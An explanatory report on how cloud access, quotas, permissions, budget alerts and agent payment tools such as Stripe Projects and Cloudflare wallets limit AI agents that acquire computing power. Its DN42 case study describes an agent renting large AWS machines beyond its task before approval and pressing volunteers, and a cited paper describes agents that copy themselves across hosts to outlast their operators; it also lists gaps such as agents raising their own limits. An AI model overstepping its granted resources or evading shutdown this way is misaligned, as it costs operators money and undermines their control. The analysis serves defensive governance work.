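# Cloud access and payment controls as limits on AI agents that acquire computing power

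## What an agent needs before it can rent a computer

An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps on its own using software tools, such as a command line, a browser or an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). Its operator is the person or firm that runs it and is responsible for its accounts and bills. An agent needs a computer to run on, and the usual way to get one quickly is to rent it over the internet from a firm called a cloud provider. US regulations call the basic form of this service infrastructure as a service (IaaS).

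To rent a machine from a cloud provider, a customer needs an account, a payment method, a credential (a key, token or password that lets software act within the account) and enough quota (the provider's limit on how many machines of a given type the account may run at once). Someone can refuse the request at each of these points. Providers set up these requirements for commercial reasons, mainly to protect against fraud, unpaid bills and sudden surges in demand. The requirements also matter for controlling AI, because a program needs a machine to run on.

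The full worry, described in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is an agent that earns money, spends it on computing power and copies itself from host to host, so that it keeps running after its operator loses interest or disappears. The paper does not claim that such an agent exists yet. Most agents today run on resources that a person provides, and whoever controls an agent's accounts and money can normally stop it by revoking a key, closing an account or letting a balance run out. How reliably this works depends on the checks an agent must pass to rent a computer and on who monitors each one.

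### One rental, from sign-up to bill

Under its published sign-up procedure, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, asks a new customer for an email address and a password, then for contact details and acceptance of a customer agreement. The customer then provides a payment method and billing address, followed by a phone number, to which AWS sends a code. Some customers also have to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. Activation usually takes minutes but can take up to 24 hours.

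The sign-up form asks for things that software does not come with, which is a different kind of obstacle for a capable agent from a hard programming task. AWS requires a phone that can receive both calls and text messages. The payment card has to belong to somebody. Legal systems do not recognise AI software as a legal actor, as Qu and colleagues point out, so some person or firm has to take responsibility for the customer agreement.

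By the end of sign-up, the provider typically holds a name, a billing address, card data, IP addresses, device identifiers and times of access. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, compiled this list from conversations and the privacy policies of large and small providers, and they warn that customers can falsify much of it. Such checks are called know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a banking term for verifying a customer's identity before or during service. Ordinary cloud sign-up is a weak KYC check because it shows that someone controls a working phone and a valid card, but not who that person is or what will use the account afterwards. Banks go much further with risky clients, even commissioning intelligence reports on a company's ultimate owners. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could borrow such methods for the few customers who want enough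 hardware to train the largest models.

The bank that issued the card can also block a sign-up. AWS does not let a sign-up continue without a valid payment method. For customers in India, it also asks for the card's security code and makes a test charge of two rupees, which it later refunds, and the customer's bank may require a one-time password. That password normally goes to the cardholder, so an agent can complete this step only if the cardholder passes it on or has given the agent access to the messages. The bank sees the merchant, the amount and the cardholder, but not what the machines are for.

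Once the account is open, its owner can issue credentials to people and software. AWS advises owners not to use the main login, the root user, for routine tasks, so an agent in a well-run account works with a key that permits only some actions. At this stage, the account owner decides whether the agent gets access, and can withhold a key, restrict it or revoke it later. The provider checks that the key is valid and covers the requested action, but this check does not show whether a person, a script or an agent is using the key.

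The agent then needs a large enough quota, the limit on how much computing power an account can rent at once. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in the edition for the company's European Sovereign Cloud, lists default quotas for new accounts of five virtual processors (vCPUs) for standard machines and zero for machines with GPUs, the kind of chip on which large AI models run. Customers can request more. According to an answer in *in general how receptive is amazon to service quotas increase requests*, a thread on AWS's support forum, AWS grants small increases automatically but reviews large ones and may ask what the machines are for. This is one of the few points at which the provider asks about purpose, and it has only the customer's word for the answer. Google Cloud's *Allocation quotas* describes a similar arrangement, with one limit for each GPU model in each region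 and another for all GPUs worldwide. Both limits may rise as a customer uses the service more, but they don't guarantee that a machine is available.

Launching a server takes one command or API request that specifies the machine type, the region and the number of machines. It requires no browser or human. A request that would take the account over its quota fails, as AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas* explains, and the software gets an error message.

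The provider meters the machine from the moment it starts. AWS charges by the second, with a 60-second minimum. Usage records are the provider's most reliable information about the customer. Heim and colleagues judge that customers can falsify a name or address but would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the record of which hardware they used and for how long. Providers also collect data on power consumption and traffic between machines, but by design they ordinarily cannot inspect the customer's code and data. A provider can therefore tell a cluster of busy GPUs from an idle web server without knowing which model is running or whether an agent started it.

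Heim and colleagues rate cutting off a cloud customer's account as highly feasible, and providers do it routinely. In 2024, however, providers could not cut off a particular model wherever it ran without looking at customers' code or data. An agent that loses one account can therefore keep operating if it has access to another, with the same provider or a different one.

Cloud providers usually bill for computing power after it has been used. The bank can still decline the charge, but that comes too late to prevent the use, and the operator and the provider must then settle who pays. A spending cap can act sooner by stopping further charges at a set limit, while an alert only reports charges.

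### Hosted models and own weights

How much of this chain matters to an agent depends on where its model runs. Many agents call a model that another firm hosts. The agent itself is then a fairly light program that sends text to the model, carries out the commands in the reply and repeats. Such an agent needs a small server and credits with the model's host. A server with two vCPUs fits within AWS's default quota of five, so the quota hardly constrains the agent. However, the agent also depends on the model's host, which can suspend its account and receives the text it sends. A cloud provider renting out a bare server does not ordinarily see that text.

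Other agents run their own copy of an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights (the numbers the model learned in training). No model host can cut off such an agent, but the agent needs GPUs. Larger models need many of them, because the weights have to fit in the GPUs' memory.

The memory needed for a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with one trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each therefore needs about 1,000 GB. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P5 instances* lists a machine with eight H100 GPUs of 80 GB each, or 640 GB in all, which is too small. The weights alone need at least 13 of these GPUs (1,000 / 80 = 12.5), which in practice means two machines with 16 GPUs between them.

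One real example is Kimi K2 Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with about a trillion parameters and 8-bit weights. vLLM is a widely used program for serving models, and the smallest set-up in its guide, *Kimi K2 Instruct*, uses 16 H800 GPUs, which also have 80 GB of memory each. All of the model's parameters have to stay loaded in memory, even though it uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word), because different tokens use different parts of the network.

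Each of the two eight-GPU machines counts as 192 vCPUs against the quota, so the agent has to request a quota of 384 vCPUs, while a new account may have a quota of zero. Even the smallest machine in the same family, with a single H100, counts as 16. An agent that runs its own weights can be blocked by the quota at its first command, while one that uses a hosted model may never be affected by it.

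Newer GPUs loosen the requirement because they have more memory. AWS's machine with eight H200s has 1,128 GB, enough for the weights of the trillion-parameter model. But vLLM by default uses only 90% of a GPU's memory, about 1,015 GB here, which leaves almost no room for the working data that a model keeps during a conversation. Storing each parameter in fewer bits also helps. At 4 bits, the same trillion parameters take about 500 GB, and Hugging Face's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* gives eight H200s as the smallest usual set-up for the 4-bit version of a sister model.

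Together, the two effects have more than offset the growth in model size, at least in this family. Kimi K3, which followed in July 2026, has 2.78 trillion parameters, and its weights, mostly at 4 bits, take up about 1.56 TB. The chip maker AMD (2026) loaded them onto eight of its 288 GiB GPUs and completed a standard test of school mathematics. AMD estimates that about 83 GiB per GPU would remain free even with a million tokens in memory, before some further overhead. Kimi K3 therefore fits on one machine, although it is nearly three times the size of Kimi K2, which needed two. Controls that detect large numbers of GPUs will catch fewer of these agents over time, whereas a default of zero works as well against a request for one GPU as against a request for sixteen. Small open-weight models need little hardware in any case; by the same formula, 30 billion parameters at 8 bits take up 30 GB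 and fit on a single 80 GB chip.

### Lent, bought and taken computing power

An agent can get a machine in three ways. An operator can lend it one, it can buy one with money it controls, or it can take one without permission. A control that works well against one of these may have no effect on another.

When an agent runs on lent computing power, the operator supplies the account, the machines and the means of payment. The operator passed the identity and card checks honestly, perhaps years before the agent existed, and would pass a stricter KYC check too, so such a check wouldn't stop the agent. Only the controls the operator set up inside the account limit the agent, such as a key with narrow permissions, a low quota or a spending cap. Without these, the agent can spend as the operator could. Such an agent is easy to stop once someone notices. Qu and colleagues call termination "trivial"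 at this stage, since shutting down the process or revoking the credentials is enough.

An agent that buys its own computing power can't rely on an operator's account, so identity checks do constrain it. Qu and colleagues expect such agents to have serious trouble with ordinary banking, because they are not natural persons, and to turn to cryptocurrency wallets, which require only a cryptographic key to control. If a seller accepts cryptocurrency and doesn't ask for a name, neither sign-up checks nor card checks stop the agent. The seller can still switch the machine off, and on Qu and colleagues' account, an agent with only one host remains dependent on that host even if it has plenty of money.

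Qu and colleagues argue that an agent escapes control when it can start new copies faster than others shut the old ones down. Access and payment controls can therefore help even if some agents get past them. A day's wait for activation, or a quota review with questions about use, slows the creation of copies, and a provider that closes accounts promptly removes them faster. Qu and colleagues conclude that centralised control affects how common such agents are but cannot rule them out, because an agent can spread across providers and countries. This seems right as a claim about what is possible, but the controls could still keep such agents few and short-lived, which is most of what one could ask of them. Qu and colleagues also argue that even a few could do disproportionate harm.

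An agent that uses a stolen cloud credential doesn't have to pass the identity and payment checks, because the account's owner has already passed them. The agent also gets the owner's quota, which may be large if the account is old and busy, so the keys to trusted accounts are worth more to a thief. Only the owner or the provider can then stop the agent, by spotting unusual use and revoking the key. If the agent instead breaks into a machine that isn't rented through a cloud account, there is no sign-up check, quota or bill that could stop it.

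Most agents that rent machines do so because a person asked them to, and every control applies to them too. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a Google Cloud customer with active billing complained that the company would not grant a single GPU for a small Korean speech synthesis project, which was expected to cost $35 to $140 a month. The form asked for a new value "between 0 and 0", and a request through the command line was automatically refused. *AWS EC2 & SageMaker GPU Instance Quota Increase Assistant* (Jamison, 2026) describes AWS's quota process as complex and error-prone for start-ups, and gives instructions that an AI assistant can use to find the right codes and write the requests. These two sources do not show how often providers turn away honest customers, but they do show why a provider would find it difficult to be stricter with agents,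 because a request for one GPU looks much the same whether it comes from a student, an assistant doing the student's paperwork, or an agent seeking the chip for its own use.

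## An agent with an unrestricted cloud key: the DN42 bill of May 2026

In May 2026 an AI agent used its operator's AWS key to rent far more computing power than its task needed, and the operator found out from charges on a payment card. Because the agent was using access its operator had given it, only limits inside the account could have held the spending down. The sums are small, but the case is documented in enough detail to estimate each limit's effect.

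### The application to DN42

DN42 is a hobby network whose members practise running internet infrastructure. They link their machines through encrypted tunnels and use the same routing protocols as large internet providers. Anyone who wants to join proposes an entry in a shared registry. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), written by a member, is the main account of the case and quotes the members' chat at length.

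On 9 May a user called JertLinc3522 posted a request on the registry's website. The poster described itself as a friendly AI agent whose user, JertLinc, wanted it to join DN42 and index the network. The agent's instructions did not allow it to write code in repositories, so it asked an administrator to write the registry entries. It gave a deadline of the following week, when its AWS key would expire.

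The volunteers told the agent to read the registration guide and closed the request. When the agent replied that it needed its user's explicit permission to write code, they told it to ask for permission. The operator agreed, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post that its author drafted from Lan Tian's account with AI assistance. The agent then submitted its own registry entry, along with a plan to scan the network every hour. The agent had stopped and asked about the one rule that the operator is known to have set, but no published record shows whether it had any instructions about money.

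The agent rented five AWS m8g.12xlarge machines for the scan before the volunteers had approved anything. Each machine had 48 vCPUs and a network connection of about 20 gigabits per second. The agent then repeatedly reminded the volunteers that the machines were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour".

The machines could not have scanned the block of 2^120 addresses that the agent proposed to cover. A DN42 member known as burble estimated that even at the full 100 Gbps, scanning a single standard subnet of 2^64 addresses would take around a thousand years, and the block contains 2^56 such subnets, or about 72 quadrillion. The DN42 volunteers noticed this, but AWS had no reason to, because a provider doesn't check whether the machines suit the task. Lan Tian explains that DN42 members generally accept scans if the person running them announces them,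 lets others opt out and keeps to a reasonable rate. But many members have connections of 100 Mbps to 1 Gbps, which the agent's traffic could have overwhelmed.

Some members then tried to waste the operator's money. They asked the agent to calculate scan times and set up an opt-out procedure. One pointed it to a page of random words built to trap AI crawlers, but the agent recognised that the page was useless.

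About 24 hours after the first request, the operator shut the agent down, complaining of the cost and "much charges on card". The operator still wanted the volunteers to accept the registry entry and promised to come back with a smaller agent and a "restricted aws key". The entry was evidently still pending, so the agent had probably never scanned DN42.

About an hour later, an email to the DN42 mailing list gave the AWS bill as $6,531.30 and included a request for donations in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. The members refused. The operator argued that a refund was due because the agent, not a human, had made the mistake. But the operator had the agreement with AWS, and the DN42 volunteers had no part in it. The operator later reported that AWS had reduced the charge to $1,894, which would be a reduction of about 71%.

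Much of this rests on the operator's word. Logan Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents, found that the original request and the email either require a sign-in or are missing from the public archive. Lan Tian's post also gives the bill as $6,531.10 in one place. Nobody has published an invoice, and the person who reported the figure was asking for money. On the first day, a DN42 member said the message didn't read like an agent's work and that the talk of a deadline suggested a scam. The public exchange with the volunteers is the best-supported part of the story because several people took part in it. The bill, its explanation and its reduction have the least support.

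### Whether the machines could have cost $6,531

List prices offer a partial check on the bill. Holori's *AWS m8gd.12xlarge Price* gives $2.7677 an hour, as of June 2026, for a machine of the same size that also has local disks, in AWS's main US region. Vantage's *m8gd.12xlarge* gives the same price. The plain m8g.12xlarge should cost no more than this, so five of them for a day should cost at most:

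5 machines × 24 hours × $2.7677 = $332

The claimed bill is almost 20 times as high. Prices vary by region, and members guessed that the machines were in Singapore, but even at double the price, the five machines would account for only about a tenth of the bill.

The operator later said that the agent had repeatedly deployed the same CloudFormation template. CloudFormation is an AWS service that creates a set of resources from a description in a file, called a template. If an agent deploys the same template again as a new set, AWS creates a second copy of everything in it and charges for both. According to the operator, the agent duplicated machines, load balancers (which spread traffic across machines) and Lambda functions (small programs that AWS runs on demand).

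This explanation can account for the size of the bill only if the agent ran many machines. If machines of this type made up the whole bill, the agent would have needed about 98 of them running for the full 24 hours, or roughly 20 deployments of five machines, all made at the start. If it had spread the deployments evenly over the day, each would have run for 12 hours on average, and it would have needed about 40 deployments.

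The quota makes the larger number harder to believe, because 98 machines use about 4,700 vCPUs. A new account has a default quota of five vCPUs, which is too few for even one m8g.12xlarge, so if the agent launched any, the operator's account must have had a much higher quota. An older account may well have had room for 240 vCPUs, but several thousand would be surprising for a hobbyist. The agent may have spread the machines over several regions, each with its own quota. Other charges may also have added to the bill. AWS charges for data leaving its network, and Lan Tian's post describes members wasting the agent's outbound traffic, which the operator did not mention in their explanation.

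The reduced charge of $1,894 is easier to explain, since it is roughly the price of running 28 such machines for a day. Repeated deployment could therefore plausibly have raised the bill well above $332, but the full $6,531 remains uncertain. The estimates below use $6,531 because the operator reported that figure, and any saving would be proportionally smaller if the true cost was lower.

It is also unclear how often agents overspend like this. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, cites an April 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which found that most enterprises running agents had had an agent-related incident in the previous year, and that more than a third of these incidents caused direct financial loss. That figure covers all financial losses, not just cloud bills. Cross's article is also unreliable, since it wrongly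 names Lan Tian as the operator. Unexpected bills are common even without agents. Jamison (2026), in *AWS Bill Shock Preventer*, a page on AWS's site, calls them one of the most common problems for start-ups.

### Permissions and quotas

The DN42 operator could have issued a narrower key, such as one that lets an agent read network settings but not create machines, or one that allows only small machines in one region. A company with several accounts can limit the permissions available in all of them through AWS service control policies. As Kelly points out, AWS can enforce such limits without waiting for billing data, so it can refuse a launch before the launch costs anything.

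People often grant software far more permissions than it needs. DevToCash's *Build an IAM Right-Sizing Agent* (2026), a guide to trimming AWS permissions, describes accounts in which someone gave a program full administrator rights "temporarily" years ago, and nobody has removed them for fear of breaking something. The guide recommends looking up which permissions the program has used and drafting a narrower policy from that record. A new agent has no such record, so its operator has to decide in advance what it may do, which is awkward when the operator is using an agent to avoid working out the steps. The DN42 operator doesn't seem to have known what the scan would require, and with a broad key didn't need to find out.

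A key's expiry date is a weaker limit. The DN42 key was due to expire the following week, but at the claimed rate of spending, each extra day would have cost another $6,500. Expiry also blocks only new requests, so machines that are already running stay on and AWS keeps charging for them. Similarly, after shutting an agent down, the operator still has to find and delete whatever it created.

Quotas limit something that permissions usually don't, which is the number of machines, and this puts a rough ceiling on spending. At Holori's price, one vCPU of this machine type costs about 5.8 cents an hour, so the most that an account can spend on such machines in a day is:

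quota in vCPUs × $0.058 × 24 hours

This comes to about $7 a day with a quota of five vCPUs, and about $332 a day with 240 vCPUs, enough for the agent's five machines. But a vCPU quota doesn't limit charges for outbound traffic or load balancers, or how long the machines run.

The DN42 agent requested ordinary processors. If it had requested GPUs on a new account, the default quota of zero would have stopped it until someone requested an increase. The agent could have done that itself, because AWS accepts such requests through its API as well as a form. A quota is therefore a firm limit only if the agent's key can't be used to raise it. DevToCash's *Build an AWS Service Quota Agent* (2026) describes an agent that monitors an account's quotas and requests increases when they run short. Its design subjects that one action to human approval and a fixed maximum.

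### Budget alerts and spending caps

AWS Budgets, the company's tool for tracking costs, relies on delayed billing data. According to AWS documentation quoted by Kelly, budget information updates up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours after the previous update, and the billing data behind it updates at least once a day. An alert can therefore reach the account owner many hours after spending passes the threshold. This delay is reasonable for a company whose engineers add a few servers a week, but an agent can make hundreds of requests between two updates.

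An account owner can attach an automatic action to a budget. In AWS's example, crossing the threshold triggers a policy that blocks the creation of more resources. That would have ended the repeated deployments, but machines already running would have kept adding to the bill. The FinOps Agent that AWS introduced in 2026 investigates unusual costs and traces them to the user or role responsible, but it leaves any changes, including shutting down machines, to people, according to TechTarget's *AWS launches FinOps agent, expands Bedrock cost tracking* (2026).

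Kelly notes that the public record doesn't show whether the DN42 operator had set up any alert. The case therefore isn't evidence that AWS's alerts failed. According to Lan Tian, the operator received a series of card charges. AWS normally bills monthly, but its customer agreement allows it to bill more often if it suspects fraud or a risk of non-payment, which may be why the charges arrived within a day. If so, the operator was alerted by a measure AWS uses to protect itself against unpaid bills.

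The other large providers offer much the same controls. Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure both check permissions and quotas on each request, and Azure applies one vCPU quota to each family of machines and another to the region as a whole. As of 2025, a budget on either service sent alerts but did not by itself stop spending. A Google Cloud customer could connect the alert to a script that switched off billing for a project, which shuts down everything in it, but this too depended on delayed cost data. Azure had a true spending cap, but only for free accounts and others that run on prepaid credit. Since July 2025, AWS has offered new customers a free plan on which they can use up their credits but can't be charged. On all three, a hard cap was therefore available mainly to beginners with little to spend, and customers lost it when they gave a card and moved to a paid plan.

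Spending limits for AI models are often stricter, but they don't cover cloud charges. Kelly reports that Helicone, a service that sits between an application and a model provider, can cap spending in cents over periods as short as a minute. Such a cap would have limited what the DN42 operator paid for the model's output, but not the AWS charges, because the agent ran those up by sending commands to AWS.

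### The same day with each control in place

The table shows the estimated cost of the first 24 hours under each control. The estimates assume that the claimed bill is right, that machines made up nearly all of it, that the agent added copies at a steady rate, and that budget data arrives after 8 to 12 hours.

| Control | What happens | Cost after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Key that cannot create machines | AWS refuses the first launch | $0 |
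| Quota of 5 vCPUs | AWS refuses the first large machine; a small one could still run | Under $7 |
| Hard cap of $100 | Everything stops after about 3 hours | $100 |
| Quota of 240 vCPUs | The five planned machines run; AWS refuses the copies | About $332 |
| Budget alert, read at once | The operator deletes everything after 8 to 12 hours | $730 to $1,630 |
| Budget action that blocks new resources | No new copies after 8 to 12 hours; existing ones keep running | $3,630 to $4,900 |
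| Card charges only | The operator stops the agent after about 24 hours | $6,531 |

The estimates for the two budget controls depend heavily on timing. If the agent created all the copies in the first hour, an alert after 8 to 12 hours would have come when the bill was already about $2,200 to $3,300, and blocking new resources then would have saved nothing. An overnight alert is also less useful than the table suggests, since it works only when somebody reads it. The $100 cap, Stripe's default when agents buy cloud services through it, would stop spending at exactly $100 only if the provider measures spending as it happens.

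A key that can't create machines also prevents an agent from doing legitimate work that needs new machines. Human approval is a compromise that lets the agent propose any machine but requires a person to agree before the request goes to AWS. In the DN42 case, a person who saw a request for five large machines might have refused it. Someone who approved it without thinking would have had another chance to refuse when the agent asked to deploy the same template again, when the bill would have been only a few dollars.

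Kelly favours this kind of check, with a separate budget for each task, placed between the agent and its tools. Waxell sells such a product, so this is also a sales argument, but the reasoning holds for any product of the kind. AWS's permissions and quotas are fixed in advance and take no account of what a particular task has already cost. A limit on the whole account can also stop everything else that shares the account. The main weakness of Kelly's approach is that an agent with its own AWS key can bypass the check by sending requests directly to AWS, so the operator also has to take the key away from the agent.

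A hobbyist can get much of the same protection without buying anything, by opening a separate account for the agent and leaving its quotas at the default. The agent can't use the higher quota that an older account has built up, and the owner can shut everything down without harming other work. The default quota would have been enough for a task like the DN42 scan. According to Cross, an adequate server costs $5 to $10 a month, and a machine that small fits within a quota of five vCPUs.

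## Agents that open cloud accounts for their users: Stripe Projects and Cloudflare

To give an agent its own account, as the DN42 operator could have done, a person normally has to fill in a sign-up form. On 30 April 2026 Cloudflare, which hosts websites and runs software on its own network, and the payments firm Stripe launched a way for the agent to open the account itself. According to Cloudflare (2026), an agent can create a Cloudflare account for its user, start a paid subscription, register a domain (a web address) and receive an API token, the credential it needs to put software online. The user doesn't have to open Cloudflare's dashboard or type in a card number.

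The agent opens the account through Stripe Projects, a command-line tool that covers dozens of services besides Cloudflare. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* (2026) noted in May that AWS, Azure and Google Cloud had nothing comparable and still required a person to create the account. Stripe had a commercial reason to go first. Banna reports in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that agents already made 70% of the requests for API resources that came through Stripe's command-line tool.

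### Catalogue, account and payment token

The protocol has three parts, which Cloudflare calls discovery, authorisation and payment. For discovery, the agent runs a command that returns a catalogue of services in a format that software can read. The system checks each provider's plans and prices every ten minutes, according to *Stripe* (Mestci, 2026), a write-up of a talk by the product's lead. The agent chooses from this catalogue based on the user's request, so a user can end up with an account at a company they had never heard of.

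Authorisation relies on the user having logged in to Stripe, which vouches for the user's identity to the provider. If no Cloudflare account exists under the user's email address, Cloudflare creates one and returns credentials that the agent can use. If an account already exists, Cloudflare asks the user to approve the connection through OAuth, a common standard that lets one service act in a customer's account at another without the password.

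The user enters a payment method once, and Stripe turns it into a separate payment token for each provider. The provider bills against this token, and neither the provider nor the agent sees the card number. By default, Stripe limits the agent's spending to $100 a month with each provider.

### The steps that still need a person

InfoQ lists four actions that people still perform: logging in to Stripe, accepting terms of service, setting up billing and deciding whether to merge the agent's code into the project. The table combines the first three with the steps in Stripe's documentation and omits the fourth because it concerns the software rather than the account.

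| Step | Does it need a person? |
|---|---|
| Logging in to Stripe | Yes, in a browser |
| Adding a payment method | Yes, once; only paid plans require it |
| Accepting a provider's terms | Cloudflare requires it, but the tool has a setting that accepts terms without asking |
| Connecting an existing provider account | Yes, once for each provider |
| Opening a new provider account | No |
| Choosing a service and obtaining its credentials | No |
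| Buying a domain or a paid plan within the limit | No |
| Raising the spending limit | Stripe documents a command for it, with no separate approval |

A person can complete all of these steps before the agent starts work. Stripe recommends that users who want to avoid browser pop-ups sign in, connect the providers, add a payment method, and then start the agent. Daytona, which rents out sandboxes (isolated machines in which an agent can run code), advertises that an agent can go from needing computing power to having a working machine "without any human in the loop". This is accurate for that step because the person acted earlier, but they approved the agent's access in general and may never see the particular purchase.

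The last row of the table matters most for control. The command that sets or raises the monthly limit, given in Stripe's *projects billing*, is part of the same tool that the agent uses to buy services. According to Stripe's documentation, every command can run without prompts, including for scripts and agents. Unless Stripe asks for further confirmation, an agent with full use of the tool could therefore raise its own limit, much as an agent with a broad AWS key can request a higher quota. The limit would still stop an agent from overspending by accident, but not from deliberately raising the limit to finish its task.

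### How far $100 a month goes

Stripe applies the limit to each provider separately. In its example, a user with a $100 limit and three providers can face charges of up to $300 a month. Stripe advises anyone who wants a fixed total to set individual limits that add up to it, such as $20 each for five providers. The general limit still applies to any provider without an individual one, so adding a sixth provider would raise the maximum total by $100 unless the user had also lowered the general limit.

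The number of providers has roughly doubled since the launch. Stripe listed 32 at the end of May 2026, Banna gives 49 after an expansion that added 16, and the list had reached 66 by late November. An agent with paid accounts at all 66 could spend $6,600 a month under the default limit, about as much as the DN42 operator claimed to have lost in a day. But most of the providers sell services such as email, search or analytics. Only 17 are listed under hosting, compute or sandboxes, and several of those are website builders. An agent with paid accounts at just those 17 could spend $1,700 a month.

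The default may also be lower for some users. Kernel, which runs web browsers in the cloud for agents, tells customers that the monthly limit is often $50 and that charges above it will fail. Kernel's Start-Up plan costs $200 a month, so an agent can't buy that plan under either default.

The limit restricts only what a provider can collect through the payment token, so a charge can fail after the agent has already used the service, as can happen with a declined card. Kernel lets some existing customers keep paying it directly to avoid double billing. Stripe's limit presumably doesn't cover those charges, since they don't go through its token.

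Patrick Hughes, a developer whom InfoQ quotes, describes an agent that keeps retrying a faulty request overnight and spends $400 on a $5 task. With one provider that charges promptly, the default limit would cap the loss at about $100, still 20 times the cost of the task. Hughes recommends a fixed budget for each run and a label on each payment request that stops a provider from charging twice if the request is repeated.

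For an agent that wants GPUs, the limit is tight. The time it buys is:

hours = monthly limit / (number of GPUs × hourly price of one GPU)

Rental prices vary widely between sellers. At an assumed $3 an hour for an H100, $100 buys 33 hours on one GPU, or about two hours on the 16 GPUs that Kimi K2 needs. Running one H100 for a full month (730 hours) would cost $2,190, which would require the combined default limits of 22 providers. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed price, because $100 covers a month on one GPU only if the GPU costs less than 14 cents an hour.

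None of the 66 providers in Stripe's November list is listed as a GPU rental service. The categories are broad, though, and a firm listed under compute or AI may offer GPUs in some of its plans. Runpod, a large GPU cloud, is missing even though it takes payments through Stripe. Stripe says its payment services have helped Runpod grow past $120 million in annual recurring revenue. Hugging Face, which hosts models and rents out GPUs, was on the list in May but not in November. No published rule excludes GPU clouds. Stripe selects the providers and names compute hosting and AI infrastructure among the categories it wants, so it could add a GPU cloud whenever the two companies agree to work together.

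An agent that calls a hosted model doesn't need a GPU cloud and can get everything it needs from the catalogue. Fly.io, Railway and Render can run its program, and OpenRouter sells access to models from many developers. The default limit is $100 a month for each provider. At a hosting provider, that would cover at least ten small servers at the $5 to $10 a month that Cross quoted for the DN42 scan. The agent's spending on models is likely to reach the limit first.

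### Stripe vouches for the customer

In an ordinary sign-up, each cloud provider runs its own checks, such as AWS's phone code and CAPTCHA. With Stripe Projects, the provider relies on Stripe's knowledge of the user instead. Mestci explains that each provider builds a connection that handles the account request without a browser, so there is no sign-up page where the provider could show a CAPTCHA or look for signs of automation.

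The strength of this check depends on what Stripe knows about the user. Stripe has legal and bank details and a sales record for a business that has taken payments through it for years, but it may have little more than an email address and a card for someone who joined last week to buy services. Cloudflare's announcement describes Stripe as attesting to the user's identity, without distinguishing between these two kinds of user. Cloudflare matches users to existing accounts by email address.

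Cloudflare also invites any other platform with signed-in users to vouch for them as Stripe does, a role it calls the orchestrator. A company that makes a coding agent could open a Cloudflare account for its user with a single API call. Cloudflare would then depend on whatever checks that company made when the user signed up, and many software platforms ask only for an email address. If a provider accepts several orchestrators without setting a minimum standard, its check on users is only as strong as the weakest orchestrator's.

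The main argument for the arrangement is that it is often safer than what people already do, which is to give agents their card numbers, passwords and broad cloud keys. Stripe Projects ties the agent's purchases to a user whom Stripe can identify at least by login and payment method, applies a spending limit from the start, and records spending by provider and month. Banna adds that agents work by default in a development environment with separate credentials, which should keep their mistakes from affecting software that customers are using. Stripe could also notice one user opening ten accounts in an hour, which no single provider could see.

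According to Mestci, the user owns the resulting accounts and can close them directly with the provider. Some developers doubted this would work well in practice. InfoQ quotes a commenter who recalled that accounts opened through Fly.io at Sentry, an error-monitoring service, could be reached only through Fly.io. An operator trying to stop an agent would want to avoid that dependence.

The arrangement also makes one login far more valuable to a thief, or to an agent acting outside its instructions. Whoever controls a logged-in Stripe session could open accounts at dozens of providers, all of which would see a customer backed by Stripe. According to Stripe's documentation, a connection to a provider stays authorised until the user removes it. The tool also writes a project's credentials to a plain-text file on the user's computer. Other users of the machine can't read this file, but software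 running under the user's account generally can, including most coding agents. When a user removes a service, Stripe shuts it down but leaves the old credentials in the file.

Payment tokens reduce the financial damage from a stolen login because the thief doesn't get the card number. They do less to restrict access to computing power, since free plans need no payment method and the thief may be able to raise the spending limit on paid ones. A stricter rule could require the user to confirm on a separate device each new provider and each increase in the spending limit. This would take honest users a few seconds each time, and an agent with only the login could not expand beyond the existing accounts.

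Such a rule wouldn't prevent ordinary mistakes within the limit. InfoQ reports that in Cloudflare's demonstration video, the user asked for the domain superseal.club and the agent bought superseal.cc. The agent had a valid login, payment token and budget, so every control worked as intended. Hughes points out that purchases like domains and subscriptions can't simply be undone.

### Cloudflare's wallets for agents

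Cloudflare tightened some of its own controls over the summer. In June it added a spending cap for AI models, which blocks further requests once a user, a model or a whole account exceeds a set budget (Cloudflare, *Control AI costs with spend limits*, 2026). The cap covers only model requests that pass through Cloudflare's gateway. For other Cloudflare charges, the company suggests in its launch post that users set budget alerts once they raise the $100 limit. Since 20 July, it has turned such alerts on by default for pay-as-you-go accounts (Cloudflare, 2026).

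On 4 August Cloudflare announced a different kind of control, a prepaid wallet. Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* describes an Account Wallet, which a person holds, and Virtual Wallets, which the person creates for agents. The wallets hold stablecoins, digital coins pegged to the dollar, which agents are meant to spend in small amounts on data, software services and AI models through the x402 payment protocol. The owner can give each Virtual Wallet an allowance, a list of approved merchants and a maximum payment size. An agent that reaches its limit has to ask a person with authority over the Account Wallet for more.

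This design would fix two weaknesses of the $100 limit. The allowance is a single total for all merchants, so it doesn't grow as the agent finds new ones. Only the holder of the Account Wallet can raise it, and the agent has a key only to the Virtual Wallet. Papper argues that a low limit gives an agent more freedom, because an owner who has put only $10 at risk has little reason to insist on approving each purchase. However, Fortune (2026) reported that the controls are optional. Identification is also optional, so an agent can give merchants a name linked to its owner's account or remain pseudonymous.

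InfoQ (2026) describes the three controls as a budget rather than a policy. They limit how much an agent spends and with whom, but not what it buys or why. If an owner approves a merchant that sells both data and computing power, an agent sent to buy data could spend its whole allowance on servers.

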